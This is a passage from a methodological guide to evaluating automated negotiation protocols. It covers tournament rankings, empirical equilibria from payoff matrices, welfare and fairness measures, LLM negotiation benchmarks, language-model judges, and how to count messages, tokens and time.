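| LuckyAgent2022 | 0.813 | 0.671 | 0.828 | 0.690 | 0.526 | 0.714 | 0.724 |
| DreamTeam109Agent | 0.797 | 0.698 | 0.743 | 0.744 | 0.623 | 0.716 | 0.721 |
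| SuperAgent | 0.816 | 0.674 | 0.802 | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.725 | 0.721 |
| MiCRO | 0.822 | 0.577 | 0.865 | 0.657 | 0.820 | 0.730 | 0.640 |

ChargingBoul came first and MiCRO tenth over all 18 opponents, but in a tournament of only these five, MiCRO would come first and ChargingBoul last. MiCRO's lead over SuperAgent is small enough to be chance, but its lead over ChargingBoul is not. A few stubborn opponents lowered MiCRO's overall average. Against one of them, ProcrastinAgent, it averaged only 0.104. A negotiation that ended without a deal scored 0, so this average suggests that most of their negotiations ended that way.

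Renting worked out the winner of all 524,268 tournaments that could be formed from two or more of the 19 agents. Every agent won some of them. ChargingBoul won about 179,000, roughly a third, while GEAAgent won 50. This calculation assumes that no agent changes its behaviour based on which other agents have entered, which seems true of these 19.

Whether agents keep memories between negotiations can also change a tournament's rankings. The 2022 agents could store data about earlier negotiations with the same opponent. When Renting deleted that data after every negotiation, DreamTeam109Agent fell from third place to 17th. Experimenters should decide in advance whether agents keep their memories, and apply that decision to every protocol. If agents do keep them, the number of encounters also affects the results. In a run of 1,000 rounds, the agents' scores shifted noticeably until about round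 400, whereas the competition had only 50 encounters.

### From a payoff matrix to an equilibrium

The results of a round robin with self-play form a *payoff matrix*, which an experimenter can use to find the equilibria. For example, suppose two users must each choose either MiCRO or Beta One to negotiate for them. Each row gives a user's average utility from one choice, taken from De Jonge's experiment in the previous section.

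| User's choice | Opponent uses MiCRO | Opponent uses Beta One |
|---|---|---|
| MiCRO | 0.745 | 0.685 |
| Beta One | 0.686 | 0.708 |

The highest number in each column marks the best reply to that opponent. MiCRO and Beta One are each the best reply to themselves. The matrix therefore has two *pure* equilibria, in which each user settles on a single agent. Either both choose MiCRO and get 0.745 each, or both choose Beta One and get 0.708 each.

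There is also a *mixed* equilibrium, in which the users choose at random. If p is the probability that the opponent uses MiCRO, the two choices are equally good when

0.745p + 0.685(1 − p) = 0.686p + 0.708(1 − p)

This gives p = 0.28, and each user then gets about 0.70, less than in either pure equilibrium. A user does better with MiCRO if the chance of meeting it is above 28%, and with Beta One if the chance is lower.

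Renting applied the same method to all 19 agents of ANAC 2022, with 2,500 negotiations for each entry in the matrix. MiCRO placed ninth in the competition and tenth in the rerun, which included a repaired version of LuckyAgent2022. Yet two MiCRO agents formed the best equilibrium, scoring 0.820 each. The highest score another agent achieved against MiCRO was ChargingBoul's 0.764. Two SuperAgents also formed an equilibrium, scoring 0.767 each. A computer search found 21 mixed equilibria, all worth less than either of these pure equilibria.

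Two copies of ChargingBoul, the winner of the rerun, were not in equilibrium, because each got 0.809 and a user who switched to MiCRO would have got 0.822. Someone who expects to meet all 19 agents equally often should still choose ChargingBoul. But if the opponents' owners have seen the same matrix and can switch agents, MiCRO is the safer choice.

### The limits of an empirical equilibrium

Comparing protocols can be ambiguous when one of them has more than one equilibrium. Suppose protocol P has two equilibria, worth 0.82 and 0.77 to each agent, and protocol Q has one, worth 0.80. P wins if the experimenter compares the best equilibria, but loses if they compare the worst. Users might settle on either of P's equilibria, so the experimenter should report both.

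An equilibrium also holds only for the strategies in the matrix. If someone writes an agent that averages 0.85 against MiCRO, two MiCRO agents will no longer be in equilibrium, even though MiCRO and the protocol haven't changed. The experimenter should therefore publish the list of strategies with the equilibrium.

Small differences can also create or remove equilibria. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues found two pure equilibria in their three-party tests, one with three MiCRO agents (0.837 each) and one with three copies of PonPoko, the 2017 winner (0.746 each). A user who switched from PonPoko to MiCRO in the second case would have lost only 0.0025. The standard error of each agent's overall average was more than 0.003, so the PonPoko equilibrium might well disappear in a repeat of the experiment. The MiCRO equilibrium is much more robust, because the best alternative to MiCRO scored 0.759.

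The method requires many more runs as the number of negotiating parties grows. With self-play, 19 agents form 190 different pairs, 1,330 groups of three and 33,649 groups of five, and the experimenter must multiply these counts by the number of scenarios, roles and protocols. A team that studies five-party negotiation will have to start with far fewer strategies.

Renting looked for a single ranking that would avoid these problems and found none convincing. Elo ratings, used in chess, rest on the assumption that if agent A beats B and B beats C, then A will beat C, which often fails in negotiation. Nash averaging, which gives more weight to strong opponents, works only when one side's gain is the other's loss. Publishing the whole matrix seems wiser, because readers can then calculate whichever average or equilibrium fits their situation.

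### A freight market where agents compete for partners

Even a complete matrix of two-party results can miss a weakness if the agents never have to compete for a partner. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) ran a tournament in a simulated freight market. They work for Freight Technologies, which develops negotiation software for the freight industry.

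Every shipper negotiates a price with every carrier at the same time, and each side gets six turns. A matching stage then decides which deals go ahead. Shippers rank their deals from lowest price to highest, and carriers rank theirs from highest to lowest. The matching ensures that no shipper and carrier who agreed on a deal would both prefer each other to the partners they got. An agent without a partner earns nothing, even if it agreed on deals.

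The researchers built nine strategies, each with a shipper and a carrier version, and ran them together. In the balanced market, all nine were present on both sides for 400 negotiations. In the other two conditions, one side had only seven. The researchers left out each of the 36 possible pairs of strategies in turn, for 12 negotiations each, so that no strategy benefited from which ones were missing. This table shows five of the nine carriers. The margin is the average amount earned above the route's reference price, counting each negotiation without a match as zero.

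| Carrier strategy | Match rate, balanced | Match rate, shippers scarce | Margin, balanced | Margin, shippers scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL: learned by negotiating alone | 62% | 16% | $90 | $41 |
| RL2: learned among rivals | 92% | 92% | $29 | $36 |
| IS: samples possible opponents | 69% | 23% | $71 | $31 |
| OPT: calculates the best offer | 79% | 76% | $80 | $75 |
| R: fixed rules | 93% | 94% | −$46 | −$62 |

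RL had learned by trial and error in negotiations with one opponent at a time, where its reward depended on the closing price and no rival could undercut it. It did well in the balanced market and even better when carriers were scarce, with a match rate of 84%. When shippers were scarce, its match rate fell to 16%. The matches it did get then earned about $255 each, compared with about $146 in the balanced market, so it was probably holding out for prices that other carriers undercut. In effect, the researchers had trained RL for a two-party negotiation protocol and used it under one that added a matching stage, a mismatch that tests in the balanced market alone would not have exposed.

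RL2 trained among rivals, with a reward for winning the match, and kept its match rate at 92%. But it earned little, which the researchers attribute to a fault in its training. The input describing its other negotiations never changed, so RL2 could not learn to respond to them. Competitive training therefore isn't the only possible reason for a stable match rate. R had no training and matched even more often, though at a loss.

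The results also depended on the agent's role. ML2, which imitates another strategy's offers, had the highest average margin among carriers in the balanced market but came eighth of nine among shippers. The researchers set each strategy's parameters once, without tuning them for the market conditions, so better settings might change the ranking.

De Avila-Armenta and colleagues then tested nine language models in smaller markets against three of the strategies: R and the two strongest, ML2 and OPT2. Each model negotiated on 40 simulated days in each role. After correction for the number of comparisons, the models lost 32 of their 36 comparisons with ML2 and OPT2, and the other four were inconclusive.

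The models were versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and each used a single prompt. None was a leading model in 2026, so the result does not show how current models would perform. Even in this group, Llama 3.3 70B earned the highest average profit of any shipper, $1,264 compared with $1,163 for R, although the difference was not statistically significant.

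The time limit distorted some of the results. The largest DeepSeek model found a partner only 2.5% of the time because its replies took about 92 seconds on average and the limit was 90. The model was too big for the memory of the researchers' graphics card, so faster hardware or a longer limit could have changed its score greatly. It still beat R by a significant margin as a carrier. R lost an average of $61 a day, which was worse than the zero scored by a model that never replied in time.

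### A minimum set of agents

Experimenters who cannot test dozens of strategies can still cover the main ways in which an agent might change the result.

| Agent | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | MiCRO, or an agent that never makes a deal | Whether sophisticated agents gain anything on this test |
| Stubborn | Repeats its favourite contract until the deadline | Whether one agent can block a deal or profit from refusing to move |
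| Conceding | Lowers its demands early | How much the rules let others take from it |
| Strong and recent | At least two, including one written for each protocol | How the protocols perform with capable users |
| Exploiting | Reports a utility of 0 for all but its favourite contract | Whether good results depend on honest behaviour |

Each protocol needs a different exploiting agent. If a mediator collects utilities, the agent can report false ones. Under alternating offers there are no utilities to report, so the agent might instead delay every reply so that its opponent has to accept a poor offer just before the deadline. Someone who didn't design the protocol should write this agent, since the designer has little reason to look hard for weaknesses.

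With two strong agents, the set has six members, which makes 36 pairings counting self-play and both roles. The sampling plan in the previous section held back 32 two-party scenarios. Running every pairing once on each scenario takes 1,152 negotiations per protocol. At three minutes per negotiation, that is about 58 hours on one machine.

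## Measuring the quality of the agreement

Suppose a team runs two protocols on the earlier five-contract example, with ten sessions each. Under protocol X, the buyer and the supplier sign contract C every time. Under protocol Y, they sign contract B, which has a higher sum than C, in seven sessions and reach no deal in the other three. Either protocol can rank higher, depending on how the team scores the sessions.

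### Eight measures

In this table, u is an agent's utility, r is its reservation value, and the subscripts number the agents from 1 to n.

| Measure | Formula | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | sessions with a deal ÷ all sessions | How often the agents reach a deal |
| Individual utility | uᵢ | How well one agent does |
| Utilitarian welfare | u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ | How much the agents get in total |
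| Egalitarian welfare | the lowest of u₁, u₂, …, uₙ | How well the worst-off agent does |
| Nash product | (u₁ − r₁) × … × (uₙ − rₙ) | How large and how balanced the gains are |
| Distance to the Pareto frontier | the smallest d(u, p) for any frontier contract p | How far the deal is from an efficient one |
| Distance to the Nash solution | d(u, N) | How far the deal is from the highest Nash product |
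| Distance to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution | d(u, K) | How far the deal is from proportional gains |

Here d is the straight-line distance between two outcomes on a plot of the agents' utilities:

d(u, v) = √((u₁ − v₁)² + … + (uₙ − vₙ)²)

N is the contract with the highest Nash product. *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026) measures how good an agreement is for both sides by its distance to N. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues include N and K among the fairness standards for ANAC.

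K is the frontier contract that gives every agent the same fraction of the largest gain it could get. When there are only a few contracts, an exact match may not exist, so an experimenter can choose the contract whose lowest fraction is highest. In the five-contract example, each agent could gain at most 0.8. B gives the buyer 75% of that and the supplier 62.5%. No other contract gives both agents more than half, so B is K as well as N.

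The two solutions can also differ. Suppose contract F gives the agents gains of 0.9 and 0.3, G gives them 0.5 each, and H gives them 0.1 and 0.9. F has the highest Nash product (0.27, against 0.25 for G), so N is F. K is G, because each agent could gain at most 0.9, and G gives both of them 56% of that maximum, while F gives the second agent only 33%.

This table applies the measures to the five contracts.

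| Contract | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash product | Distance to frontier | Distance to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.45 |
| B | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.22 |
| D | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.50 |
| E | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

### Counting the sessions that fail

A failed session has a sum of 0.2, because each agent receives its reservation value of 0.1. Protocol Y's average sum over all ten sessions is

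0.7 × 1.3 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.97

| Measure | Protocol X | Protocol Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 100% | 70% |
| Average sum, agreements only | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| Average sum, all sessions | 1.20 | 0.97 |
| Buyer's average, all sessions | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Supplier's average, all sessions | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Average Nash product, all sessions | 0.24 | 0.21 |

Y scores higher when only agreements are counted, but X scores clearly higher when failed sessions are included. Y would have to produce a deal in more than 91% of its sessions to catch up. The buyer still does slightly better under Y, however, because B is worth enough to it to make up for three failures. A company choosing rules for its own purchasing agent could therefore prefer Y, while a marketplace operator could prefer X based on the same sessions.

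The score assigned to failed sessions also affects the comparison. If the team scored them as 0 instead of 0.1, the buyer's average under Y would fall to 0.49 and the buyer would seem to prefer X.

Averaging over agreements alone is even riskier when scenarios differ. Suppose the best possible sum is 1.3 in an easy scenario and 0.7 in a hard one. A protocol that finds the best contract in both averages 1.0, while one that finds it in the easy scenario but reaches no agreement in the hard one averages 1.3. The second protocol gets the higher average even though it did no better in either scenario.

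*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) reports results that show how much this can matter. Two copies of a language model, Qwen3-235B, negotiated ten terms of a car purchase. In some conditions, one or both received a ranked summary of the other's priorities. Each condition had 100 trials. Utility runs from 0 for no deal to 1 for an agent's ideal contract. The published averages cover only completed deals; their standard errors are too small for failed trials to have been counted as zeros. The last column multiplies each sum by the share of trials that ended in a deal.

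| Who had information | Sum, deals only | No deal | Sum, all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.096 | 13% | 0.954 |
| Buyer | 1.106 | 12% | 0.973 |
| Seller | 1.120 | 22% | 0.874 |
| Both | 1.148 | 14% | 0.987 |

Informing only the seller ranks second when only completed deals are counted, but last when all trials are included. Among completed deals, it also seems to help the buyer, whose average rises from 0.650 to 0.719. That apparent benefit depends on leaving out the failures, since the buyer's average over all trials hardly changes (from 0.566 to 0.561). The increase from 13 to 22 failures could be chance, so the experiment does not establish that informing the seller does harm.

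### How each measure can mislead

A high agreement rate may only mean that the agents accept any deal. The rate also depends on whose consent counts. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeats a test in which six parties negotiate over a construction project. The main measure counts a final deal as a success if at least five parties, including two with a veto, reach their minimum scores. A stricter measure requires all six to do so. Over 20 games, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 85% of the time by the main measure and Qwen2.5-7B 65%. By the stricter measure, the larger model succeeded 0% of the time and the smaller one 25%.

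Carrasco Pollo and colleagues added the utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash measures to check whether models were raising the total at one party's expense. The sum alone would not show this. In the five-contract example, C and D both have a sum of 1.2, but the buyer gets 0.5 from C and only 0.3 from D.

Egalitarian welfare has the opposite weakness, since it depends only on the lowest utility. It ranks E above A and D, even though E is the only contract that both agents would want to replace. Averaging can also hide that the agents take turns doing badly. If a protocol produces A and D in alternate sessions, the worst-off agent in each session gets 0.25 on average, but across sessions the buyer averages 0.6 and the supplier 0.55. A report should state whether it averages the lowest utility from each session or takes the lowest of the agents' average utilities.

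The Nash product rewards both a high total payoff and an even split, which helps to break ties between outcomes with the same total. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) uses Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to yield and both do badly if neither does. The sum of payoffs is often the same whether both players yield (mutual cooperation) or only one does, while the Nash product and the egalitarian measure are highest only when both yield.

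Researchers calculate the Nash product in different ways. The usual definition multiplies gains over reservation values. *GT-HarmBench* measures gains from each player's lowest payoff in the game, while Carrasco Pollo and colleagues multiply the utilities themselves. In the five-contract example, multiplying utilities puts A (0.18) above E (0.16), but multiplying gains puts E (0.09) above A (0.08). A scoring program should also check for losses before it multiplies, because two losses produce a positive score. If two agents both sign a contract worth 0.2 less than no deal, the product of their gains is −0.2 × −0.2 = 0.04.

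The distance to the Pareto frontier shows whether the agents left mutual gains unclaimed, but not who got what. A has a distance of 0 even though the supplier gets almost nothing from it. The distances to N and K depend on the split, but they don't distinguish unfairness from waste. E is closer to B than either A or D is.

The car-purchase results show why it helps to report both kinds of distance. In a second experiment, Cosentino and colleagues found that informing both sides cut the average distance to the frontier from 0.084 to 0.053, so the agents wasted less. But the distance to the Nash solution fell only from 0.240 to 0.228, so their deals stayed about as lopsided as before.

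### The Nash product when issues interact

When issues are independent, the Pareto frontier usually bulges outward, and a single contract near the middle has the highest Nash product. Interdependent issues can bend the frontier inward. Fujita, Ito and Klein (2010), in *A Secure and Fair Protocol that Addresses Weaknesses of the Nash Bargaining Solution*, point out that several Nash solutions can then exist, all with poor total welfare and fairness. Marsa-Maestre and colleagues warn that the Nash product can become very misleading in such scenarios.

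Here is a small frontier of this kind, with reservation values of 0.

| Contract | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Sum | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.80 | 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.200 |
| L | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.05 | 0.200 |
| M | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.194 |
| R | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.15 | 0.150 |

J and L tie for the highest Nash product. R has a higher sum than either, and M is fairer than either. The tie makes the distance to the Nash solution ambiguous. If a scoring program uses L as the target, agents that sign J are 0.78 away from it, although J is equally a Nash solution.

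The problem remains even when there is only one Nash solution. On the earlier frontier with both values of α at 0.25, that solution is the even split, which has the lowest sum.

An experimenter who uses interdependent issues should list all the Nash solutions, measure the distance from the agreement to the nearest one, and also report the sum of the utilities and the lowest utility. Fujita and colleagues propose a protocol that first finds the Pareto frontier and then uses a separate measure of fairness to choose an agreement from it.

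### Adding utilities needs a common scale

A utility of 0.7 may represent a different benefit for the buyer than for the supplier. Each agent's scale usually runs from its own worst contract to its own best, and those may be $1,000 apart for the buyer and $50,000 apart for the supplier. Doubling all the supplier's utilities, including its reservation value, would change none of its choices. But it would change the sums in the five-contract example to 1.3 for A, 1.9 for B, 1.9 for C and 2.1 for D, so D would replace B as the contract with the highest sum.

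The Nash product doubles for every contract, so B still has the highest. Adding a constant to one agent's utilities doesn't matter either, as long as its reservation value moves by the same amount. The choice of K is also unaffected, because it depends only on fractions of each agent's largest gain. But the distances to N, K and the frontier change, since stretching one agent's scale gives its shortfall more weight. Egalitarian welfare also needs a common scale, because otherwise there is no way to tell which agent is worst off.

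Money can provide a common scale for adding up both sides' gains. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu et al., 2026) introduces AgenticPay, a benchmark of 160 buying and selling tasks in which agents negotiate a price together with terms such as delivery speed or the length of a lease. Both sides value every term in money. A dollar off the price gains the buyer a dollar and costs the seller a dollar, so it doesn't change the total. The agents can raise the total only by finding terms that one side values more than they cost the other. Adding the amounts still assumes that a dollar matters equally to both parties.

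Without a common unit, a team can find out how much its result depends on the scales. Suppose one unit of the buyer's utility is worth k units of the supplier's. Protocol Y then has the higher total over all sessions if

0.52k + 0.45 > 0.50k + 0.70

which requires k to be more than 12.5. X's lead is therefore fairly safe. The comparison among agreements alone is much less so. If the supplier's units are worth more than twice the buyer's, C has a higher sum than B and Y loses its advantage.

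### Comparing with the best deal and with no deal

Some scenarios allow better results than others, so researchers often divide a result by the best one available. AgenticPay divides both agents' utilities by the largest total they could have reached. Benac and colleagues calculate the best possible sum and Nash product for their many-party games by letting a central planner choose everyone's actions at once. This calculation ignores the order of turns, so real players may be unable to reach those values under any protocol.

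A percentage of the maximum can flatter a protocol if no deal is already worth a lot. Suppose both agents in the five-contract example had reservation values of 0.35 instead of 0.1. Contract E, with a sum of 0.8, would score 0.8/1.3 = 62%. But a protocol that never produced a deal would score 0.7/1.3 = 54%. It is more informative to measure how much of the available gain the agents captured:

(sum reached − sum with no deal) ÷ (best sum − sum with no deal)

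For E, the score is 0.1/0.6, or 17%. The formula gives 0 for no deal and 1 for the best contract. A negative score means the agents lost more in total than they gained.

The method becomes unstable when there is little to gain. If the best contract adds only 0.01 to the total, a difference of 0.005 moves the score by 50 percentage points. One remedy is to add up the results across scenarios before dividing, as *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) does with Nash products. If a protocol reaches 0.30 out of 0.30 in one scenario and 0 out of 0.02 in another, dividing the totals gives 94%, while averaging the two percentages gives 50%. Dividing the totals suits a user who cares most about the scenarios with the most at stake, because averaging the percentages gives every scenario equal weight.

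### A benchmark that separates offers from talk

All these measures require knowing what the agents agreed. If a seller writes "I might manage $80", a reader can't be sure whether that is an offer. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, April 2026) presents a benchmark that avoids this problem. Two language models, one as buyer and one as seller, haggle over the price of one product for up to ten rounds. Each knows only its own price limit. They use separate commands to make an offer, accept or reject one, and send a message. Only offers and acceptances are binding, so a program can calculate every score from the log.

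The benchmark measures three things:

- **Individual rationality** is whether an agent respects its limit. The violation rate is the share of negotiations in which it accepts a price that leaves it worse off than no deal.
- **Strategic effectiveness** is how much an agent gets for itself. Bergemann and colleagues measure its average utility, both over all sessions and among deals alone, and its share of the surplus. If the seller's limit is $60, the buyer's is $100 and they settle on $85, the surplus is $40. The buyer gets 15/40 of it, or 37.5%, and the seller 62.5%.
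- **Allocative efficiency** is whether the two agents make a deal when there is something to gain. The measure is the deal rate.

Bergemann and colleagues tested five models from 2025. Each model negotiated as both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over 600 products, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. For 400 of the products, there was a price both sides could accept. For the other 200, the seller's minimum price was above the buyer's maximum, so any deal was a mistake by at least one agent. A single deal rate for all 600 products would be misleading, because a perfect pair of agents would score 67% and a pair that made a deal every time would score 100%. The researchers report results for the two groups separately.

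This table covers the 400 products on which both sides could gain. "Captured" is the surplus share multiplied by the deal rate, so negotiations that end without a deal count as zero.

| Model | Buyer: share in deals | Buyer: captured | Seller: share in deals | Seller: captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 46.3% | 77.0% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 43.4% | 72.6% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 33.1% | 49.6% | 45.7% |
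| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 32.1% | 57.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 21.0% | 57.6% | 54.7% |

DeepSeek-V3 came third as a buyer and last as a seller, so an average over both roles would hide its weakness as a seller. Sellers generally did better than buyers, possibly because they named the first price. An agent that concedes quickly may get a smaller share of each deal without making more deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and had both the lowest share and the lowest deal rate (86.4%).

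On products where no good deal existed, o3 as a buyer almost never broke its own limit, but 5% of its negotiations ended with the seller accepting a loss. Against GPT-4.1 the figure was 11.5%. The violation rate showed these losses, which o3's own results would not have. Someone choosing a protocol for a public marketplace would want to know how often its rules let one agent push another into a losing deal.

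Bergemann and colleagues used one protocol throughout, so their results compare models. A team could use the same measures to compare protocols, but would need to adjust them for negotiations over several issues. When price is the only issue, every price between the buyer's and seller's limits produces the same total gain, so the agents can waste value only by missing a deal. The deal rate is then a reasonable measure of efficiency, although it counts a missed gain of $5 the same as one of $500. With several issues, the deal rate is not enough because agents can also waste value in the deals they reach. The five models that Liu, Gu and colleagues tested ran out of time in only 0.6% to 8.2% of tasks, but their agreements left 33% to 43% of the possible joint surplus unclaimed.

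### Computed scores and language-model judges

A computed score is repeatable because the same log and formula always give the same number. Some outcomes, such as whether the parties felt fairly treated, have no formula, so researchers increasingly ask a language model to judge them. *PieArena* (2026) reports negotiated payoffs separately from judges' scores for lying and reputation.

In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), a model judge read pairs of negotiations in random order and chose the one in each pair that was better for the buyer. It usually preferred the method that also led on computed utility, which is some evidence that its judgments are reliable. But when utilities are available, asking a judge who got the better deal adds little.

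The choice of judge affects the scores. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) had two models score the same 2,070 runs by AI agents. Based on each system's average scores, the two judges ranked the systems in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.95 or more, but one judge was more generous than the other on one measure and stricter on another. Comparing two protocols with the same judge is therefore safer than comparing scores with a paper that used a different judge. Agreement between judges doesn't prove they are right, because both may favour the same irrelevant feature, such as polite wording.

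Judges can also change their standards between cases. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested a remedy in which the judge writes its criteria once for each question and applies them to every pair of answers. This reduced two measures of inconsistency by 16.1% and 11.0%, but much of the inconsistency remained.

Human opinion is the natural check, but people also disagree, so a judge that matches one expert may well contradict another. For *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), legal experts scored 50 mediation cases on each of three measures. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.613 on the risk of a lawsuit, 0.529 on whether the parties had reached consensus, and lower still on how satisfied the parties were.

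A correct judgment can still be misinterpreted. In the test that Carrasco Pollo and colleagues repeated, GPT-4 read each conversation to decide whether agents had leaked their secret scores. Most leaks in the repeated runs happened because the software published an agent's private notes when the agent's reply lacked a formatting marker, so they were not part of a negotiating strategy.

*Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games* (2026) sensibly uses judges only where no single correct answer exists. For a negotiation with known preferences, this means computing all eight measures in the table and using the judge only for matters such as honesty or tone. Where the format allows it, the team should hide from the judge which protocol produced each conversation. People should also check a sample.

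### Choosing a primary measure

The team should name one primary measure in its written claim before it runs the comparison. It should choose that measure based on who will use the result.

A railway that owns all its agents cares about their total utility, so it can use the average sum. A company choosing rules for its own purchasing agent can use that agent's average utility. A marketplace operator needs both sides to keep coming back, so it might choose the Nash product, or the sum with a minimum that every agent must reach. If a failed negotiation would stop a factory, the agreement rate may matter most, with a requirement that no agent accepts less than its reservation value. The written plan should always state the formula, the scale, the value of a failed session and the order of averaging.

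Combining everything into one score does not avoid the choice. AgenticPay's main score for a deal in the first round is

20 + 80 × 4 × (buyer's share) × (seller's share)

where each share is a fraction of the largest possible total. A deal that achieves the full total but gives it all to the buyer scores 20. A deal that wastes half of it and splits the rest evenly scores 40. Some users would agree with that ranking and others would not, but the final number doesn't reveal that the formula has decided the matter for them.

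The separate measures are more useful than the overall score. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost the same overall scores, 35.6 and 34.8. Claude's agreements were near the frontier more often (21.2% vs. 14.5%), but many of those were lopsided. The two models reached agreements that were both efficient and reasonably even about as often, 8.5% of the time for Claude and 8.1% for GPT-5.4.

The other measures therefore belong beside the primary one as a *profile*, with each role listed separately. Charts of these profiles can exaggerate small differences. Bergemann and colleagues plot the worst model at 0 and the best at 1 on every axis, so seller deal rates of 91.7% and 95.6% appear at opposite ends of the scale. Printing the original values avoids this.

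If the team comparing X and Y had chosen the average sum over all sessions, counting failures at the reservation value, it would report that X scored higher, 1.20 to 0.97. The profile would also show that X always produced a deal, that Y's deals had a higher sum, and that the buyer averaged 0.50 under X and 0.52 under Y. An operator who adopts X should expect some buyers to ask for Y.

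## Measuring messages, time and computation

Suppose the manager in a contract net announces a task to ten bidders, receives ten bids and awards one contract. If the announcement counts as ten messages, the total is 10 + 10 + 1 = 21. If it counts as one, the total is 12. A rival protocol that assigns the same task with 15 messages can therefore appear to need fewer or more messages than the contract net, depending on how the experimenter counts the announcement.

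### What counts as a message

Each way of counting suits a different network. On a shared radio channel, one transmission can reach all ten bidders, so counting the announcement once makes sense. Over the internet, the manager's computer usually sends each bidder a separate copy. An experimenter can log both the transmissions (12) and the deliveries (21), but still has to state in the written claim which number decides the comparison.

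The counting rule must also cover messages that only some versions of a protocol send. For example, the FIPA version of the contract net notifies the nine losing bidders, which raises the number of deliveries from 21 to 30. If every recipient acknowledges every message, the total doubles.

Some algorithms do part of their work before the main search begins. In *BnB-ADOPT*, Yeoh, Felner and Koenig (2014) compared three algorithms for distributed constraint optimization (DCOP), all of which use estimates of future costs to guide their search. ADOPT and BnB-ADOPT got these estimates from a separate procedure that ran beforehand, while NCBB calculated its own during the search. A count that starts with the search would include this work for NCBB but not for the other two.

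Broadcasts can make up a large share of an algorithm's messages. *Asynchronous Forward Bounding for Distributed COPs* (Gershman, Meisels and Zivan, 2014) describes AFB, a DCOP algorithm in which agents take turns adding their values to a partial assignment. Each time an agent adds a value, it sends a copy of the assignment to every agent that has not yet chosen a value. Those agents reply with estimates of the least cost they will add. With ten agents, a single pass without backtracking takes 45 copies, 45 replies and 9 messages that hand over the assignment, for a total of 99. If each broadcast counts as one message, the total is 63.

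Synchronous Branch-and-Bound, the simpler algorithm from the earlier two-sensor example, needs 9 messages for the same pass because its agents do not ask for estimates. Yet Gershman and colleagues found that AFB outperformed it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates let agents abandon poor partial assignments early, so they make far fewer passes. The count should therefore cover everything an algorithm does to reach a solution.

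### Message size

An algorithm can send fewer messages without sending less data. *Asynchronous Partial Overlay* (Mailler and Lesser, 2006) compares its algorithm, APO, with an older one, AWC, on problems in which connected agents must choose different colours from a set of three. In sparse problems with 30 agents, APO sent an average of 1,117 messages and AWC sent 2,432. But APO's messages were about twice as long, so both algorithms sent about 32,000 bytes. In the largest and densest problems, APO sent about a twelfth as many messages as AWC and a sixth as many bytes.

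For agents built on language models, the usual unit of size is the token, and agents can read far more tokens than they write. Suppose two agents exchange ten messages of 100 tokens each, and each sender rereads the whole conversation before writing. They write 1,000 tokens in total. The sender of the second message reads 100 tokens, the sender of the third reads 200, and so on up to 900 for the tenth, for a total of 4,500. With twenty messages, they write 2,000 tokens but read 19,000.

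Broadcasting a 200-token announcement to ten language models takes 200 tokens to write and 2,000 to read. Experimenters should report tokens read and tokens written separately, since providers often charge different prices for them. They should also separately report any tokens a model uses for private reasoning before it replies, because these add to the computation but not to the messages.

### Rounds, cycles and seconds

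| Clock | What it measures | When it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | Turns, as the protocol defines them | When a round involves more work under one protocol than under another |
| Cycles | Steps in which agents read all waiting messages and reply | When some agents compute much more per step than others |
| Wall-clock time | Seconds that pass during the run | When the machines differ, or simulated agents share a processor |
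| Simulated time | Seconds the run would take with agents on separate machines | When the assumed message delays are unrealistic |
| NCCCs | Constraint checks along the longest chain of dependent steps | When agents do a lot of work other than checking constraints |

The number of messages in a round depends on the protocol. With three agents, a round of SAOP contains three turns, while a round of AMOP contains three offers and up to nine votes. A limit of 3,000 rounds would therefore allow AMOP agents to send several times as many messages as SAOP agents.

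When agents work at their own pace, they may count different numbers of rounds. *Building a Truly Distributed Constraint Solver with JADE* (2015) describes tests on seven small problems with up to four agents, in which the agents sometimes finished the same problem with different iteration counts. When this happens, the experimenter has to state whether they are reporting the highest count or the average.

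In each cycle, an agent processes all the messages in its queue and sends replies, which the recipients process in the next cycle. The number of cycles therefore gives the length of the longest chain of messages between agents. Yeoh and colleagues recommend counting cycles when communication takes much longer than processing. They expected this measure to become more useful as processors got faster, but with language models, processing often takes longer than communication. A model may need ten seconds to write a reply that takes a few milliseconds to deliver, so a cycle lasts about as long as the slowest model takes to answer.

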